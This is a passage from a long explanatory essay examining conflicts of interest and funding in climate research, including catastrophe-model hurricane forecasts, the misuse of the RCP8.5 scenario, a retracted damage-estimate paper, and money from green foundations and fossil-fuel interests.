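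The 2008 panel lowered the expected rate of major hurricanes from 0.9 to 0.8 a year, a fall of 11%. This cut the increase over the long-run average by more than a third, but St. John calls it a one-third fall in risk. In December 2008 RMS described the result as consistent with earlier findings. It gave clients the lower numbers in a confidential report in April 2009, too late for many of that year's reinsurance contracts. An RMS vice president denied that the company had publicised the increase and played down the decrease, and said it had followed the same timetable both times. A broker told St. John that underwriters had adopted the five-year rate quickly when it raised estimated losses but were less committed to it when it lowered them.

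RMS charged large insurers and reinsurers $1 million or more a year, so it had reason to give them the kind of forecast they wanted, even if it believed the numbers. Before Katrina, some reinsurers had been looking for confirmation that global warming was increasing the threat, and others in the industry wanted short-term odds to show investors. Shah wrote, "There is no commercial advantage for us to overstate the risk." RMS did have a reputation to lose, and St. John reports no instruction to inflate the numbers.

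### Hurricane papers without declared interests

Scientists also work with modelling companies outside such panels. In a presentation to actuaries, RMS (2011) named one associate professor who had helped with its simulations and another who had reviewed the hazard part of its model. Readers of either scientist's hurricane papers might want to know about this work.

Weinkle, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest, Funding Support, and Author Affiliation in Peer-Reviewed Research*, looked for conflict-of-interest disclosures in 82 articles published between 1994 and 2023 on how climate change affects the physical properties of hurricanes. None of the articles' 331 authors declared a conflict, so the researchers could not test whether authors with declared conflicts reached different conclusions.

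They did find other associations. The odds that a paper found a link between climate change and hurricanes (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it didn't) were 17.2 times as high for papers published in 2016 or later as for earlier ones. If half of the earlier papers had found a link, for example, about 95% of the later ones would have. The odds were also 8% higher for each extra point of a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles.

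Papers whose first author worked for a government were more likely to recommend a policy, with an odds ratio of 5.44. This may be because advising on policy is part of a government scientist's job, or because agencies hire people who want to do so. Government affiliation did not significantly predict whether a paper found a climate link.

An earlier draft also reported that papers with funding from non-governmental organisations were more likely to find a climate link. Only nine had such funding, and the same author appeared in seven of them, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of one scientist's views. They dropped the finding during peer review, as Weinkle explains in *Let's talk about conflicts of interest in climate change research*. Even in a larger sample, the association might only reflect which researchers the organisations chose to fund.

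The draft compared the absence of disclosures with rates of 17% to 33% in biomedical fields. These percentages probably come from research that *The disclosure of potential conflicts of interest among editors* also cites, in which 16.6% to 32.6% of studies in two major medical journals had at least one author with a conflict. Because the percentages are shares of studies rather than authors, the same rates would mean conflicts in 14 to 27 of the 82 hurricane papers, far fewer than a reader might expect from applying them to 331 people. Reviewers also objected that climate science has fewer conflicts than clinical research. Weinkle agreed but said her team had found examples that should have led to at least a few disclosures.

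The Western Journal's *Researchers Notice Very Special Item Missing from 82 Separate 'Climate Science' Studies* said that all 331 authors had conflicts of interest and failed to disclose them, but the study found only that none had declared any. The article also repeated the withdrawn finding about non-governmental funding. Weinkle does not think the lack of declarations was malicious, and she says her work does not assess the strength of the evidence on climate and hurricanes.

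In a companion study of journals in meteorology and atmospheric science, Weinkle and her co-authors found that nearly all had a disclosure policy, so missing rules are not the main reason authors fail to disclose their interests. But the policies varied in detail, and the researchers who classified them sometimes disagreed about what the policies required. Weinkle suspects that authors know they must name their funders but are unsure what else to disclose, such as a seat on a campaign group's board or unpaid advice to a regulator. Non-disclosure agreements may prevent others from disclosing their interests.

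A lack of clear rules has also protected authors on the other side of the climate debate. Willie Soon, a solar physicist who doubts that people are the main cause of warming, did not disclose funding from the Southern Company in a 2010 paper on climate policy. The company generates electricity and had lobbied against stricter limits on greenhouse gases. BioEd Online's *Earth science wrestles with conflict of interest policies* reports that the journal had no disclosure policy.

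### Why scientists expect stronger storms

Emanuel, one of the four scientists in Bermuda, explains how warming should affect hurricanes in *Critique of Chapter 6 "Extreme Weather" in the DOE review* (Emanuel, 2025), a response to a US Department of Energy report. A hurricane draws its energy from warm seawater, and conditions in the sea and air limit how strong its winds can get. Greenhouse gases raise that limit, so a larger share of hurricanes should become intense. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, nearly twice as much for every 10°C, so the storms should bring more rain. Emanuel says observations now confirm both predictions and a third, that hurricanes strengthen faster than they used to.

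He also says there is no scientific consensus that hurricanes will become more frequent. The physical case therefore gives little support to RMS's forecast for 2006 to 2010. That case concerns the strength and rainfall of storms over decades, whereas RMS needed to know how many major hurricanes would reach the American coast within five years.

Emanuel ran a simulation to show how little can be learned from counting landfalls. He generated 10,000 artificial records for 1920 to 2024, each with an average of 2.2 American landfalls a year and an underlying rise of 20%. A standard statistical test detected the rise in only about 12% of them. When the underlying rise was 50%, the test detected it in about 40%. Critics are right that the actual landfall record is flat, but the underlying rate could still have risen substantially.

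Some of the observations that Emanuel cites come from papers published in 2019 or later, so better evidence may explain part of the difference that Weinkle and colleagues found between papers from before and after 2016. Changes in what journals prefer to publish could also have contributed, and the study cannot separate the two.

### A loss record from an insurer's website

Researchers also disagree about whether hurricanes have become more destructive. To compare old storms with new ones, they estimate what each would cost if it struck today, a calculation called normalisation. Hurricane Alicia, for example, did $3 billion of damage in Texas in 1983. *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States* (Muller, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) multiplies this by 2.48 for inflation, 2.07 for growth in wealth per person and 1.87 for growth in local population, which gives $28.8 billion in 2022.

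About fifteen years ago, Pielke and a former student helped ICAT, a company that sold catastrophe insurance, put their normalised losses on its website. ICAT later altered the figures. *We Found an Excel File Online* (2024), an article in Pielke's newsletter The Honest Broker, says that someone replaced the losses after 1980 with a government series that counted more kinds of damage, including federal flood insurance claims. Someone also added 50 loss estimates of unknown origin. Several research papers have since used the altered file.

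*Trends in U.S. Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Damage, 1900–2022* (Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock, 2024) found that normalised damage had grown by about 1% a year, which would more than triple it over the whole period. The paper attributed the growth "substantially but not entirely" to climate change. Pielke says that the change of method in 1980 explains all of it. By his own count, ICAT's totals exceed the official ones by 12% before 1980 and by 41% afterwards, a jump of about 26%. Growth of 1% a year would raise average damage by about 80% between the midpoints of the two periods, so the jump looks too small to explain all of the growth.

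*Reply to Pielke (2025)* repeats the original analysis with the dataset Pielke prefers. The growth fell to 0.6% a year and was no longer statistically significant. The reply also questions that dataset, because it contains 39 normalised losses with no corresponding original loss and puts the damage from Katrina at $82 billion, while the National Hurricane Center's best estimate is $125 billion.

Pielke has said that ICAT's interns compiled the file to market insurance, but this does not show that anyone altered it to exaggerate a trend. The researchers in the dispute also have positions to defend. Pielke prefers a dataset that he co-authored, with Weinkle as lead author. Weinkle has also testified to the US Senate about ties between climate researchers and finance. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, republishes Pielke's newsletter. The *Proceedings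 of the National Academy of Sciences* refused Pielke's request to retract an earlier paper that used the ICAT file. Pielke reports in *A THB Follow Up* that Emanuel, who had edited the paper, agreed with the refusal.

The team behind the Alicia calculation included an employee of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and two people from risk consultancies, and the paper lists these affiliations. The team attributes rising damage mainly to inflation, coastal building and growing wealth. This account of the climate is less alarming than Willoughby's, although more building on the coast also creates demand for reinsurance. Muller and colleagues declined to fit a trend because the older damage figures mix estimates from the Red Cross, insurers and newspapers. They published their data and calculations so that others could check them. Only 4% of highly cited climate-risk studies from 2021 and 2022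 shared both their data and their code, according to Dartmouth Engineering's *Dartmouth Researchers Call for More Transparency in Climate-Risk Science* (2026).

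## Worst-case climate scenarios and the funders, banks and journals that used them

The damage from climate change by 2100 depends partly on how much coal, oil and gas people burn, which nobody can forecast. Researchers therefore use scenarios, each describing one possible course of emissions. In the 2010s, many studies of climate damage used RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas concentrations, and called it "business as usual", which made an extreme case sound like the expected one. Some critics say that rich donors and financial firms helped spread this label.

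### What RCP8.5 assumes

In RCP8.5, a "representative concentration pathway", greenhouse gases and other influences trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre by 2100, compared with pre-industrial times. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, explains that climate modellers needed new inputs by 2010, in time for the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. Full scenarios of population, wealth and technology would have taken too long, so researchers chose four levels of heating from the existing literature, between 2.6 and 8.5 watts, and left colleagues to work out what kinds of society could produce them. That work appeared in 2017, about five years late.

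Emissions reach the highest level only if several things go badly at once. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) combined a large population, slow income growth and modest technical progress with no climate policy. People in such a world need a great deal of energy and get much of it from coal, burning about six and a half times as much in 2100 as the world did in 2019. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate was that RCP8.5 would bring 4.3°C of warming by the last two decades of the century.

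Modellers have good reason to study such a scenario, because a large effect from greenhouse gases is easier to distinguish from the usual year-to-year variation in temperature. Planners may also want to know how bad things could get. But more than 90% of the other published scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions than RCP8.5. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped to develop the four pathways, told McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, that it had always been a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

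Riahi's team, which developed RCP8.5, described it in 2011 as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning that it lay at the upper end of the futures without climate policy. Other researchers called it simply "business as usual". Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four pathways without any climate policy, so people comparing action with inaction tended to use it.

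The developers of the pathways had warned against using the difference in damage between RCP8.5 and RCP2.6, the lowest pathway, to measure the benefit of cutting emissions. RCP2.6 assumes three billion fewer people than RCP8.5, so that difference also reflects population size.

### Three donors and a report

In *Climate Cooking*, Pielke argues that political money helped to establish the label in the scientific literature. In November 2012 Tom Steyer, who had just stepped down from the hedge fund he led, invited environmentalists and Democratic party figures to his Californian ranch to discuss how to make climate change "feel real and immediate". They persuaded him to concentrate on the economic cost of climate change. Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, and Henry Paulson, a former head of Goldman Sachs and Republican Treasury secretary, joined him. Each of the three gave $500,000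 to Risky Business, a project that aimed to make the threat feel "potentially devastating to the business world".

The project hired the Rhodium Group, a research consultancy, and Risk Management Solutions, the hurricane modeller whose five-year forecast had raised Florida's insurance bills. The project's first report, published in June 2014, called RCP8.5 the closest scenario to business as usual and based its economic analysis on it.

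Researchers then gave 11 talks based on the project at that year's main American meeting of earth scientists, and papers followed in *Science* in 2016 and 2017, which Pielke considers unusual. The 2017 paper projected that the poorest third of American counties would lose between 2% and 20% of their income by late this century under "business-as-usual emissions". Its most extreme result was a 10% loss for the whole American economy, in a case with 8°C of warming. Pielke says this became the headline figure of the government's National Climate Assessment in 2018. One of the assessment's lead authors had worked on Risky Business and was under contract to the Rhodium Group, and Pielke could find no disclosure of that contract in the assessment.

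The donors funded the project openly. Wagner and Camuzeaux, in *"Risky Business" stands out in growing sea of climate reports*, named all three in 2014 and praised the project for uniting a Republican, a Democrat and an independent. They were writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for limits on emissions. The donors said they wanted to change business opinion, and Pielke describes their motive as political. The consultancies had a clearer commercial interest, because they sell analysis of the risks the report described.

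Pielke discloses his own grievance against Steyer. Leaked emails showed in 2016 that Steyer had funded a think tank's successful campaign to remove Pielke as a writer for the news site FiveThirtyEight.

### The label was older than the money

Riahi's team published the phrase more than a year before Steyer's meeting and almost three years before the first Risky Business report. Very high baselines were in use even earlier. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, note that the IPCC's first report in 1990 had a business-as-usual scenario with 2.9°C to 6.2°C of warming. They blame the IPCC for later giving RCP8.5 the same label, even though it had declined to judge how likely the pathways were. They say the IPCC wanted new results to be comparable with old ones, and modellers wanted a strong signal. They conclude that the technical needs of climate modelling,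 not climate policy, drove the design of the scenarios.

In 2000 the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios without saying which was most likely. Some environmental groups objected that this made it look as if emissions might fall a little without any policy.

The donors may still have helped to spread the label. Pielke counts more than 6,700 papers since 2011 that mention both RCP8.5 and "business as usual". By April 2024, the two *Science* papers each had a little over 1,100 citations. Even if every paper citing them used the label and none cited both, those citing papers would make up only about a third of Pielke's total. The real share must be smaller, although the National Climate Assessment may have influenced researchers who never read either paper. Pielke also suggests that more than 100,000 papers have cited work containing the mistake, a figure he reaches by assuming 15 citations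 for each of the 6,700 papers. That counts citations rather than citing papers, and one paper can cite dozens of the 6,700.

He concedes that the three donors were "not entirely responsible" for the misuse of the scenarios. The record supports a modest version of his argument, that donors paid to publicise a mistake researchers were already making.

### Weinkle's testimony

In March 2023 Jessica Weinkle, who led the research on undeclared interests in hurricane papers, testified to the US Senate Budget Committee that "a dynamic system of conflicts of interest" among researchers, campaign groups and the financial industry kept implausible scenarios in use (Weinkle, 2023). She listed the Federal Reserve, the White House budget office, foreign central banks and leading sellers of catastrophe models among those using them.

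Weinkle gave three main examples. The first was the development of scenarios for central banks. Some of the researchers who do this work are also lead authors of IPCC reports, and Bloomberg Philanthropies, the ClimateWorks Foundation and the Bezos Earth Fund have helped to pay for it. The second was Risky Business, but she relied partly on an article by Pielke, so her testimony is not independent support for his argument. The third was McKinsey. She said the firm had defended its use of RCP8.5 by citing a journal article by its own scientific consultants, who had not declared their work for McKinsey or their association with Wellington, an asset manager. One of these consultants soon became a White House adviser.

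Weinkle also counted articles in three leading journals that mentioned climate change along with words such as "insurance" or "bank". The number had risen sharply, which she took as a sign that science and finance were entwined. This is weak evidence, because an economist can study insurers without taking their money, and the count would rise anyway as journals published more about climate change.

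Her figure of $40 billion for the "climate intelligence" industry, which Pielke and Ritchie also use, deserves some caution too. Her source was a press release in which the start-up Cervest announced that it had raised $30 million and would lead this new market. Cervest had an obvious reason to make the market sound large.

### The defence of RCP8.5 and its retirement

The White House adviser Weinkle had in mind was Philip Duffy, who with Christopher Schwalm and Spencer Glendon wrote the best-known defence of RCP8.5, published in 2020. If Weinkle is right about the consulting, readers should have been told, but they can judge the paper's argument without knowing who paid whom. Schwalm and his co-authors added up the carbon dioxide emitted since 2005 and compared the total with the four pathways. According to a summary by TABLE, a research platform on the future of food, RCP8.5 was the closest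 match up to 2020 and would still be the closest in 2030. By 2050, under the policies in force when the paper was written, the total would fall midway between RCP8.5 and the much lower RCP4.5.

A close match in the early years is weak evidence that a scenario is right. The climate researcher Glen Peters pointed out to Hausfather that all scenarios look right at first, because modellers start them from the same year. RCP8.5 is extreme because of how much coal use grows in later decades.

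Schwalm's team also argued that warming could release more carbon from nature, for example from thawing ground. When researchers ran climate models with RCP8.5's emissions and let the carbon cycle respond, heating averaged 8.75 watts per square metre instead of 8.5. A middling scenario without climate policy gave about 6.5 watts, so an extra quarter of a watt would not raise it to 8.5, although models that represent permafrost better might add more.

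In January 2020 Hausfather and Peters wrote in *Nature* that the world of RCP8.5 "becomes increasingly implausible with every passing year". Solar and wind power had quickly become cheaper, and coal use had declined slightly since 2014. Experts still disagreed about the odds. Energy specialists in one survey gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, while research co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus estimated a 35% chance that emissions would exceed it. In *BAU wow wow*, the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to see researchers drop the words "business as usual" but thought the change "not very substantive".

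The scenario's developers have since dropped it themselves. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, among them Riahi, judge its emissions to have "become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. They call plausibility a subjective judgement and give no probabilities. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compares the old and new sets:

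| | Previous set | New set (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest warming in 2100 | 1.5°C | 1.6°C |
| Highest warming in 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C |

The middle scenario, which resembles present policies, reaches 2.9°C of warming in 2100 and has a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. Weinkle had told the Senate that even RCP4.5 was at the upper edge of the plausible range. That limit now looks too low, since McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions over the past decade have followed RCP4.5 more closely than RCP8.5.

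President Trump responded to the change in May 2026 by wrongly announcing that the UN's top climate committee, the IPCC, had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC does not develop the scenarios. His administration had already listed RCP8.5 in a 2025 executive order as an example of misleading science, and it was right that presenting the scenario as a likely outcome misleads people. But the revision removed the lowest scenarios as well as the highest, and the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without temporarily exceeding it.

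The developers of RCP8.5 eventually retired it, which suggests that financial interests were not strong enough to keep it in use. But they took about fifteen years to do so, and during that time many companies sold forecasts based on it.

### A projected loss of $38 trillion a year

In April 2024 *Nature* published a paper by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. PIK announced it in *38 trillion dollars in damages each year* (2024). The paper estimated that even if the world cut its emissions drastically at once, climate change would make average incomes 19% lower by mid-century than they would otherwise have been. Under high emissions, they would be about 62% lower by 2100. Levermann warned of "catastrophic consequences" if the world stayed on its present path.

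The 19% loss is relative to an economy without climate change, so people could still be richer than they are today. An economy that would have doubled from 100 to 200 would instead reach 162. This mid-century figure depended little on RCP8.5, because past emissions had already caused most of the warming expected by then.

Kotz and his colleagues used records from more than 1,600 regions over 40 years to estimate how changes in temperature and rainfall had affected economic growth, both immediately and up to ten years later. The delayed effects matter a great deal because they add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a hot year cuts growth by half a percentage point. The economy finishes 0.5% smaller if the effect ends there, but more than 5% smaller if growth is also half a point lower in each of the next ten years.

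In November 2024 the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, adopted the paper's damage estimates for the scenarios its members use to test banks. According to NGFS (2024), projected losses in 2050 rose from 2–5% of world output to 7–15%. The network warned that the estimates were very uncertain and that the true losses might be worse. The World Bank, the OECD and the budget offices of the United States and Britain also used the paper.

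PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) states that the institute paid for most of the research from its own budget. Outside funders, named in the paper, funded Kotz's position. The institute still had an interest in the network's choice. Its scientists also supplied other model data for the scenarios, according to PreventionWeb's *Newly published climate scenarios for the financial system*, and adoption by central banks brings an institute prestige and further work.

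Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, criticised the estimates within weeks. He argued in December 2024 that the statistical case for the long delays was arbitrary. The institute's members stood to gain from lower damage estimates, because higher ones could lead regulators to demand more capital from banks. His doubts were nevertheless reasonable, and other researchers soon raised similar ones.

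### One country's data

Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, tested the result by removing one country at a time from the data. The Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* reports that the projections hardly changed until they removed Uzbekistan. The projected loss then fell from 19% to 6% in 2050, and from 62% to 23% in 2100.

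Someone had converted Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999 at the wrong kind of exchange rate. When the series switched to another source in 2000, the economy appeared to shrink by almost 90% in one year. The World Bank's figures for annual change over the past 40 years range from a fall of 0.2% to growth of 7.7%. The largest swings have the most influence on a statistical model's results, so a few false ones in a small country could triple a global estimate. Similarly, one wrong survey answer can produce most of a national total for cybercrime.

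Christof Schötz found a separate fault. Neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together, so 1,600 regions do not provide 1,600 independent pieces of evidence. Kotz and his colleagues had not allowed for this properly, and when Schötz did, he calculated that their results were no longer statistically significant.

The Potsdam team corrected the Uzbek data, but also changed how the model handled economic trends and allowed for links between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their new mid-century estimate was 17%, with a likely range of 6% to 31% instead of 11% to 29%. Hsiang objected that scientists should not alter an experiment to get the answer they want. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored links between distant regions that belong to the same economic zone.

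*Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction, and the team retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) said that the institute took full responsibility and that the researchers would submit a new version. The same day, NGFS (2025) told users to keep the retraction in mind. It promised an updated method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and said a new independent scientific committee would advise it.

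### Error and interest

Nothing in this record suggests that a funder wanted a false number. A mistaken currency conversion is an ordinary error, and the researchers acknowledged it. Their critics' interests also don't explain the criticism. Schötz held a post at the Potsdam Institute himself. Hsiang did most to discredit this estimate, although Pielke associates him with alarming ones and he led the 2017 *Science* paper that Pielke traces to Risky Business. Hsiang did have a professional stake, because he had published rival estimates of the cost of warming.

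Financial and commercial interests may have had more influence on how carefully people checked the result. One of *Nature*'s reviewers had "a hard time in believing the results", which were about three times as high as earlier estimates, but later approved the paper. Pielke's *Too Big to Fail* (AEI, 2025) gives a timeline of what followed. Schötz sent *Nature* his critique in May 2024, three weeks after publication, and Hsiang's team sent theirs that September. On 6 November the journal posted a warning about the paper's reliability, the same week the central banks' network released its new scenarios. *Nature* did not publish either critique until August 2025.

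Pielke suspects that the journal held them back until the Potsdam team had a replacement ready, because the new version appeared on the same day as the critique by Hsiang's team. Journals often let researchers prepare a reply before printing a criticism, which would also explain the date. The network's conduct is harder to excuse, because its members had months to ask about a public warning, but it did not add a disclaimer to its website until August 2025.

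### Whether journals reward alarm

Two years earlier, the climate scientist Patrick Brown had accused leading journals of favouring alarming results. In September 2023, a week after *Nature* published his paper on warming and Californian wildfires, he wrote in the online magazine The Free Press that he had deliberately left out other causes, such as poor forest management and fires started by people. He believed a paper about climate alone was more likely to be accepted. He did not say its results were false. Brown worked for the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that often criticises framing climate change as a catastrophe, so his accusation suited his employer.

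Magdalena Skipper, the editor of *Nature*, replied that the reviewers had raised the missing causes and that Brown's team had argued against including them. This considerably weakens his example but does not refute his wider claim, because researchers may shape their papers to suit what they think editors want, even if editors do not want it. Steven Davis, one of his co-authors, said nobody knew whether the journal would have rejected a different paper.

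Harlos, Edgell and Hollander looked for such a bias in 2017, using 1,154 experimental results from 120 articles on climate change. They found no sign that researchers or journals were suppressing results that showed no effect. But the effects reported in the abstracts, the summaries that most readers see, were larger than those in the rest of the articles, and the difference was greatest in the most prestigious journals. Weinkle's team found a similar association with journal prestige in the hurricane papers. Editors who prefer clear and striking findings on any subject would produce the same pattern without wishing to cause alarm.

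## Climate campaigning: green donors, fossil-fuel companies and rival forecasts of ruin

Journals can attract readers without frightening them, but a campaign group has to persuade people to pay for work whose results they will rarely see. Environmental groups raise much of their money by warning about climate change. Fossil-fuel companies have also paid for warnings that climate policy would hurt jobs and incomes.

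### Why campaign groups might favour alarm

A donor who gives $50 to help stop a coal mine can't easily tell whether her gift made any difference. She has to judge the group by what it tells her, and a letter about collapse may seem to deserve her money more than one about a moderate risk. When several groups compete for the same $50, the calmest may lose it, and the groups that frighten donors most effectively can then grow faster.

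The political scientists Alexander Cooley and James Ron described in *The NGO Scramble* (2002) how competition for funds affects well-meaning organisations. Many of the aid agencies they studied depended on short, renewable contracts. In the refugee camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire, agencies knew that people responsible for the Rwandan genocide controlled the camps and were taking some of the aid. An agency that left in protest could expect a rival to take over its contract. In *Advocacy Organizations and Collective Action* (2010), Aseem Prakash and Mary Kay Gugerty liken campaign groups to firms, in that they look for a niche, build a brand and compete for supporters. They accept that campaigners have principles, but think that groups choose their causes and tactics partly to ensure their own survival.

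By this reasoning, groups will tend to tell funders what the funders want to hear, which may or may not be alarming. Erlandsson, Nilsson and Västfjäll (2018) found in experiments that people liked cheerful charity appeals better than distressing ones, but the distressing ones raised at least as much money. The experiments did not test climate warnings, so they give only modest support to the idea that climate alarm pays.

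Large foundations have often funded calmer campaigns. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, describes the Energy Foundation, which several rich American foundations set up in 1991 to distribute their money. It tried to win over politicians and business leaders with scientific evidence and promises of economic benefits. Critics complained that it had created a movement of reformers too polite to fight the oil companies, and alleged that grantees who questioned its aims were warned they might lose their funding. If so, the threat of losing money pushed grantees towards moderation. Other researchers examined the grants and found that the foundations had also supported local activists and a wider variety of strategies than the critics claimed.

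### What 19 foundations paid for

In 2010 a bill to cap American greenhouse gas emissions failed in Congress, and many funders reconsidered their approach. Nisbet compiled 2,502 grants that 19 large foundations made for climate and energy work in the United States over the next five years. The grants totaled $556.7 million, or about $111 million a year.

| Purpose of grants, 2011–2015 | Amount | Share |
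|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and mobilising the public | $151.5 million | 27% |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | $140.3 million | 25% |
| Cutting emissions and adapting to climate change | $91.4 million | 16% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | $72.6 million | 13% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | $69.4 million | 12% |
| Cleaner transport | $21.0 million | 4% |
| Other low-carbon energy | $10.5 million | 2% |

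The foundations clearly cared about public opinion, but Nisbet sorted their grants by purpose and did not measure how alarming the resulting messages were. An advertisement for cheap solar power and a film about drowned cities would both count as communication.

Only $542,000, about 0.1% of the total, went to general research in climate or atmospheric science. These foundations therefore paid for very little of the research behind the warnings. They had more influence over which remedies the public heard about. No grant promoted nuclear power, although it had an important part in cutting emissions in several expert studies. The Park Foundation gave $175,000 to groups opposing it.

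Four foundations supplied 52% of the money. Nisbet writes that 20 organisations received more than half of it, but by his own totals they received $230.4 million, or 41%. Even so, a few donors could strongly influence which groups grew.

Nisbet had to leave out the Sea Change Foundation, an important funder, because he could find no public information about its grants, and he had figures from ClimateWorks, another large funder, for only two of the five years. His total also excludes individual donors such as Tom Steyer, a backer of Risky Business, who spent about $150 million over successive elections to mobilise voters for Democratic candidates. Nisbet discloses that the Nathan Cummings Foundation helped pay for his research.

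He also warns that foundations support many of the academics and journalists who might otherwise scrutinise them. About $12 million of the grants went to nonprofit news organisations. In *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he complains that some funders had a "bunker mentality" and met legitimate criticism with open hostility.

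### The Climate Emergency Fund

In Nisbet's data, most of the money for mobilising the public about climate change went to large national groups, but the Climate Emergency Fund, which wealthy American donors set up in 2019, specialises in supporting disruptive protest. It has supported Just Stop Oil in Britain, two of whose members threw tomato soup over Van Gogh's glass-covered *Sunflowers* in October 2022. In August 2022 the New York Times reported that the fund had given away just over $7 million. Aileen Getty, a granddaughter of the oil magnate J. Paul Getty, had contributed $1 million, and the film director Adam McKay pledged $4 million that September. The fund says it pays only for legal activities, such as recruitment and training.

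This is an unusually clear case of funding selection, because the fund openly looks for groups that treat climate change as an emergency. Margaret Klein Salamon, a clinical psychologist who became its director in 2021, had already argued for years that campaigners should put the public into "emergency mode".

After the soup protest, some people online speculated that Getty, an oil heiress, was paying activists to make environmentalists look ridiculous. Her family had not owned Getty Oil since 1984, and she publicly defended the protest. People looking for a hidden motive could have read her donation either as support for alarmism or as an attempt to sabotage the environmental movement.

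In September 2024 a British judge sent the two protesters who had thrown the soup to prison, one for two years and the other for 20 months. Greed is a poor explanation for why they took that risk.

### The Sierra Club and the gas industry

The Sierra Club, one of the oldest and largest American environmental groups, received $48.9 million, more than any other organisation in Nisbet's data. Most of this came from the foundations of Michael Bloomberg and the MacArthur family to fight coal. A few years earlier, the club had taken money from a business that stood to profit from a campaign against coal.

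Michael Brune, who became the Sierra Club's executive director in 2010, wrote in the club's *Clean Energy* that from 2007 the club had received more than $26 million from subsidiaries of Chesapeake Energy, a large natural gas company, or people connected with it. Most of the money came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon. The club was campaigning to close coal-fired power stations, and electricity companies that close them often burn gas instead, so the case closely fits Yandle's model of Baptists and bootleggers.

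The club opposed coal before the gifts began and after they ended, so gas money does not explain that hostility. Its friendliness towards gas looks more suspicious. The World (2017) reports that Brune's predecessor, Carl Pope, vocally supported gas and joined McClendon on trips to promote it while the anonymous donations were arriving. In the Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012), members of a local chapter complained that the national organisation had held back on fracking, in which companies inject fluid at high pressure to release gas from rock. They kept hearing that the country needed gas as a "bridge fuel".

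Pope may well have believed this. Burning gas releases much less carbon dioxide than burning coal, and Time's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* reported that many other large environmental groups had backed gas for the same reason.

Brune writes that he learned of the donations while scientists and local chapters were warning the club about the effects of drilling. He urged the board to stop taking the money, and it did, turning down a further $30 million. The club's policy on gas hardened at about the same time. The timing fits the suspicion that the donations had softened the policy, but it can't show that they did, because the club had also changed its director and received new evidence.

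The club's disclosure was much worse than its decision. It told the public nothing until February 2012, about two years after it had stopped accepting the money. Corporate Crime Reporter, a newsletter, asked about gas money that week and waited two days for an answer. The club then offered an interview with Brune and pointed to the story that Time had just published. The newsletter accused the club of trying to mislead its own members only days earlier. Environmentalists often criticise free-market think tanks for hiding their donors, and the same criticism applies to the club.

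### Ninety-one organisations and $900 million

The sociologist Robert Brulle, then at Drexel University, studied those think tanks in a 2014 paper in *Climatic Change*. He identified 91 American organisations that opposed action on climate change, with a combined income that averaged just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. Many people have since quoted this figure as the amount spent each year on denying climate change.

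The figure was the organisations' total income. Many of them, such as the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, also work on taxes, schools, health care and foreign policy, and Brulle could not tell how much they spent on climate. Counting all their income as climate spending therefore overstates the amount.

Brulle also traced $558 million in foundation grants to these organisations over the eight years, about $70 million a year, or 8% of their income. Again, the grants were for work of every kind. From 2008 he could trace few gifts from the foundations of ExxonMobil and the Koch family, who own a large oil and chemicals business. Over the same years, Donors Trust, which passes on money without naming the original donors, grew to supply about a quarter of the traceable foundation funding. The records don't show whether the same people were now giving in secret, though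 the timing invites that suspicion.

Nisbet's total for environmental grants happens to be almost the same as Brulle's for the environmentalists' opponents, but the two don't measure the same thing, because Nisbet counted only grants for climate and energy. If he had used the method that gave Brulle the $900 million figure, he would have counted The Nature Conservancy's entire income, which was close to $1 billion a year. The conservancy received only $19.4 million over five years from the grants he studied, and much of its other money goes to protecting land.

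A grant to a think tank does not prove that the donor bought its opinion. Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* notes that think tanks and their wealthy donors often share libertarian views, which are hard to reconcile with giving governments more power over energy.

### Willie Soon's sponsors

In 2015 Greenpeace and the Climate Investigations Center released records of payments for the work of Willie Soon, the solar physicist who had left the Southern Company's funding out of his 2010 paper. The New York Times reported that he had accepted more than $1.2 million from the fossil-fuel industry over about a decade and had not disclosed this conflict of interest in at least 11 papers since 2008. He called his papers "deliverables" in correspondence with his sponsors.

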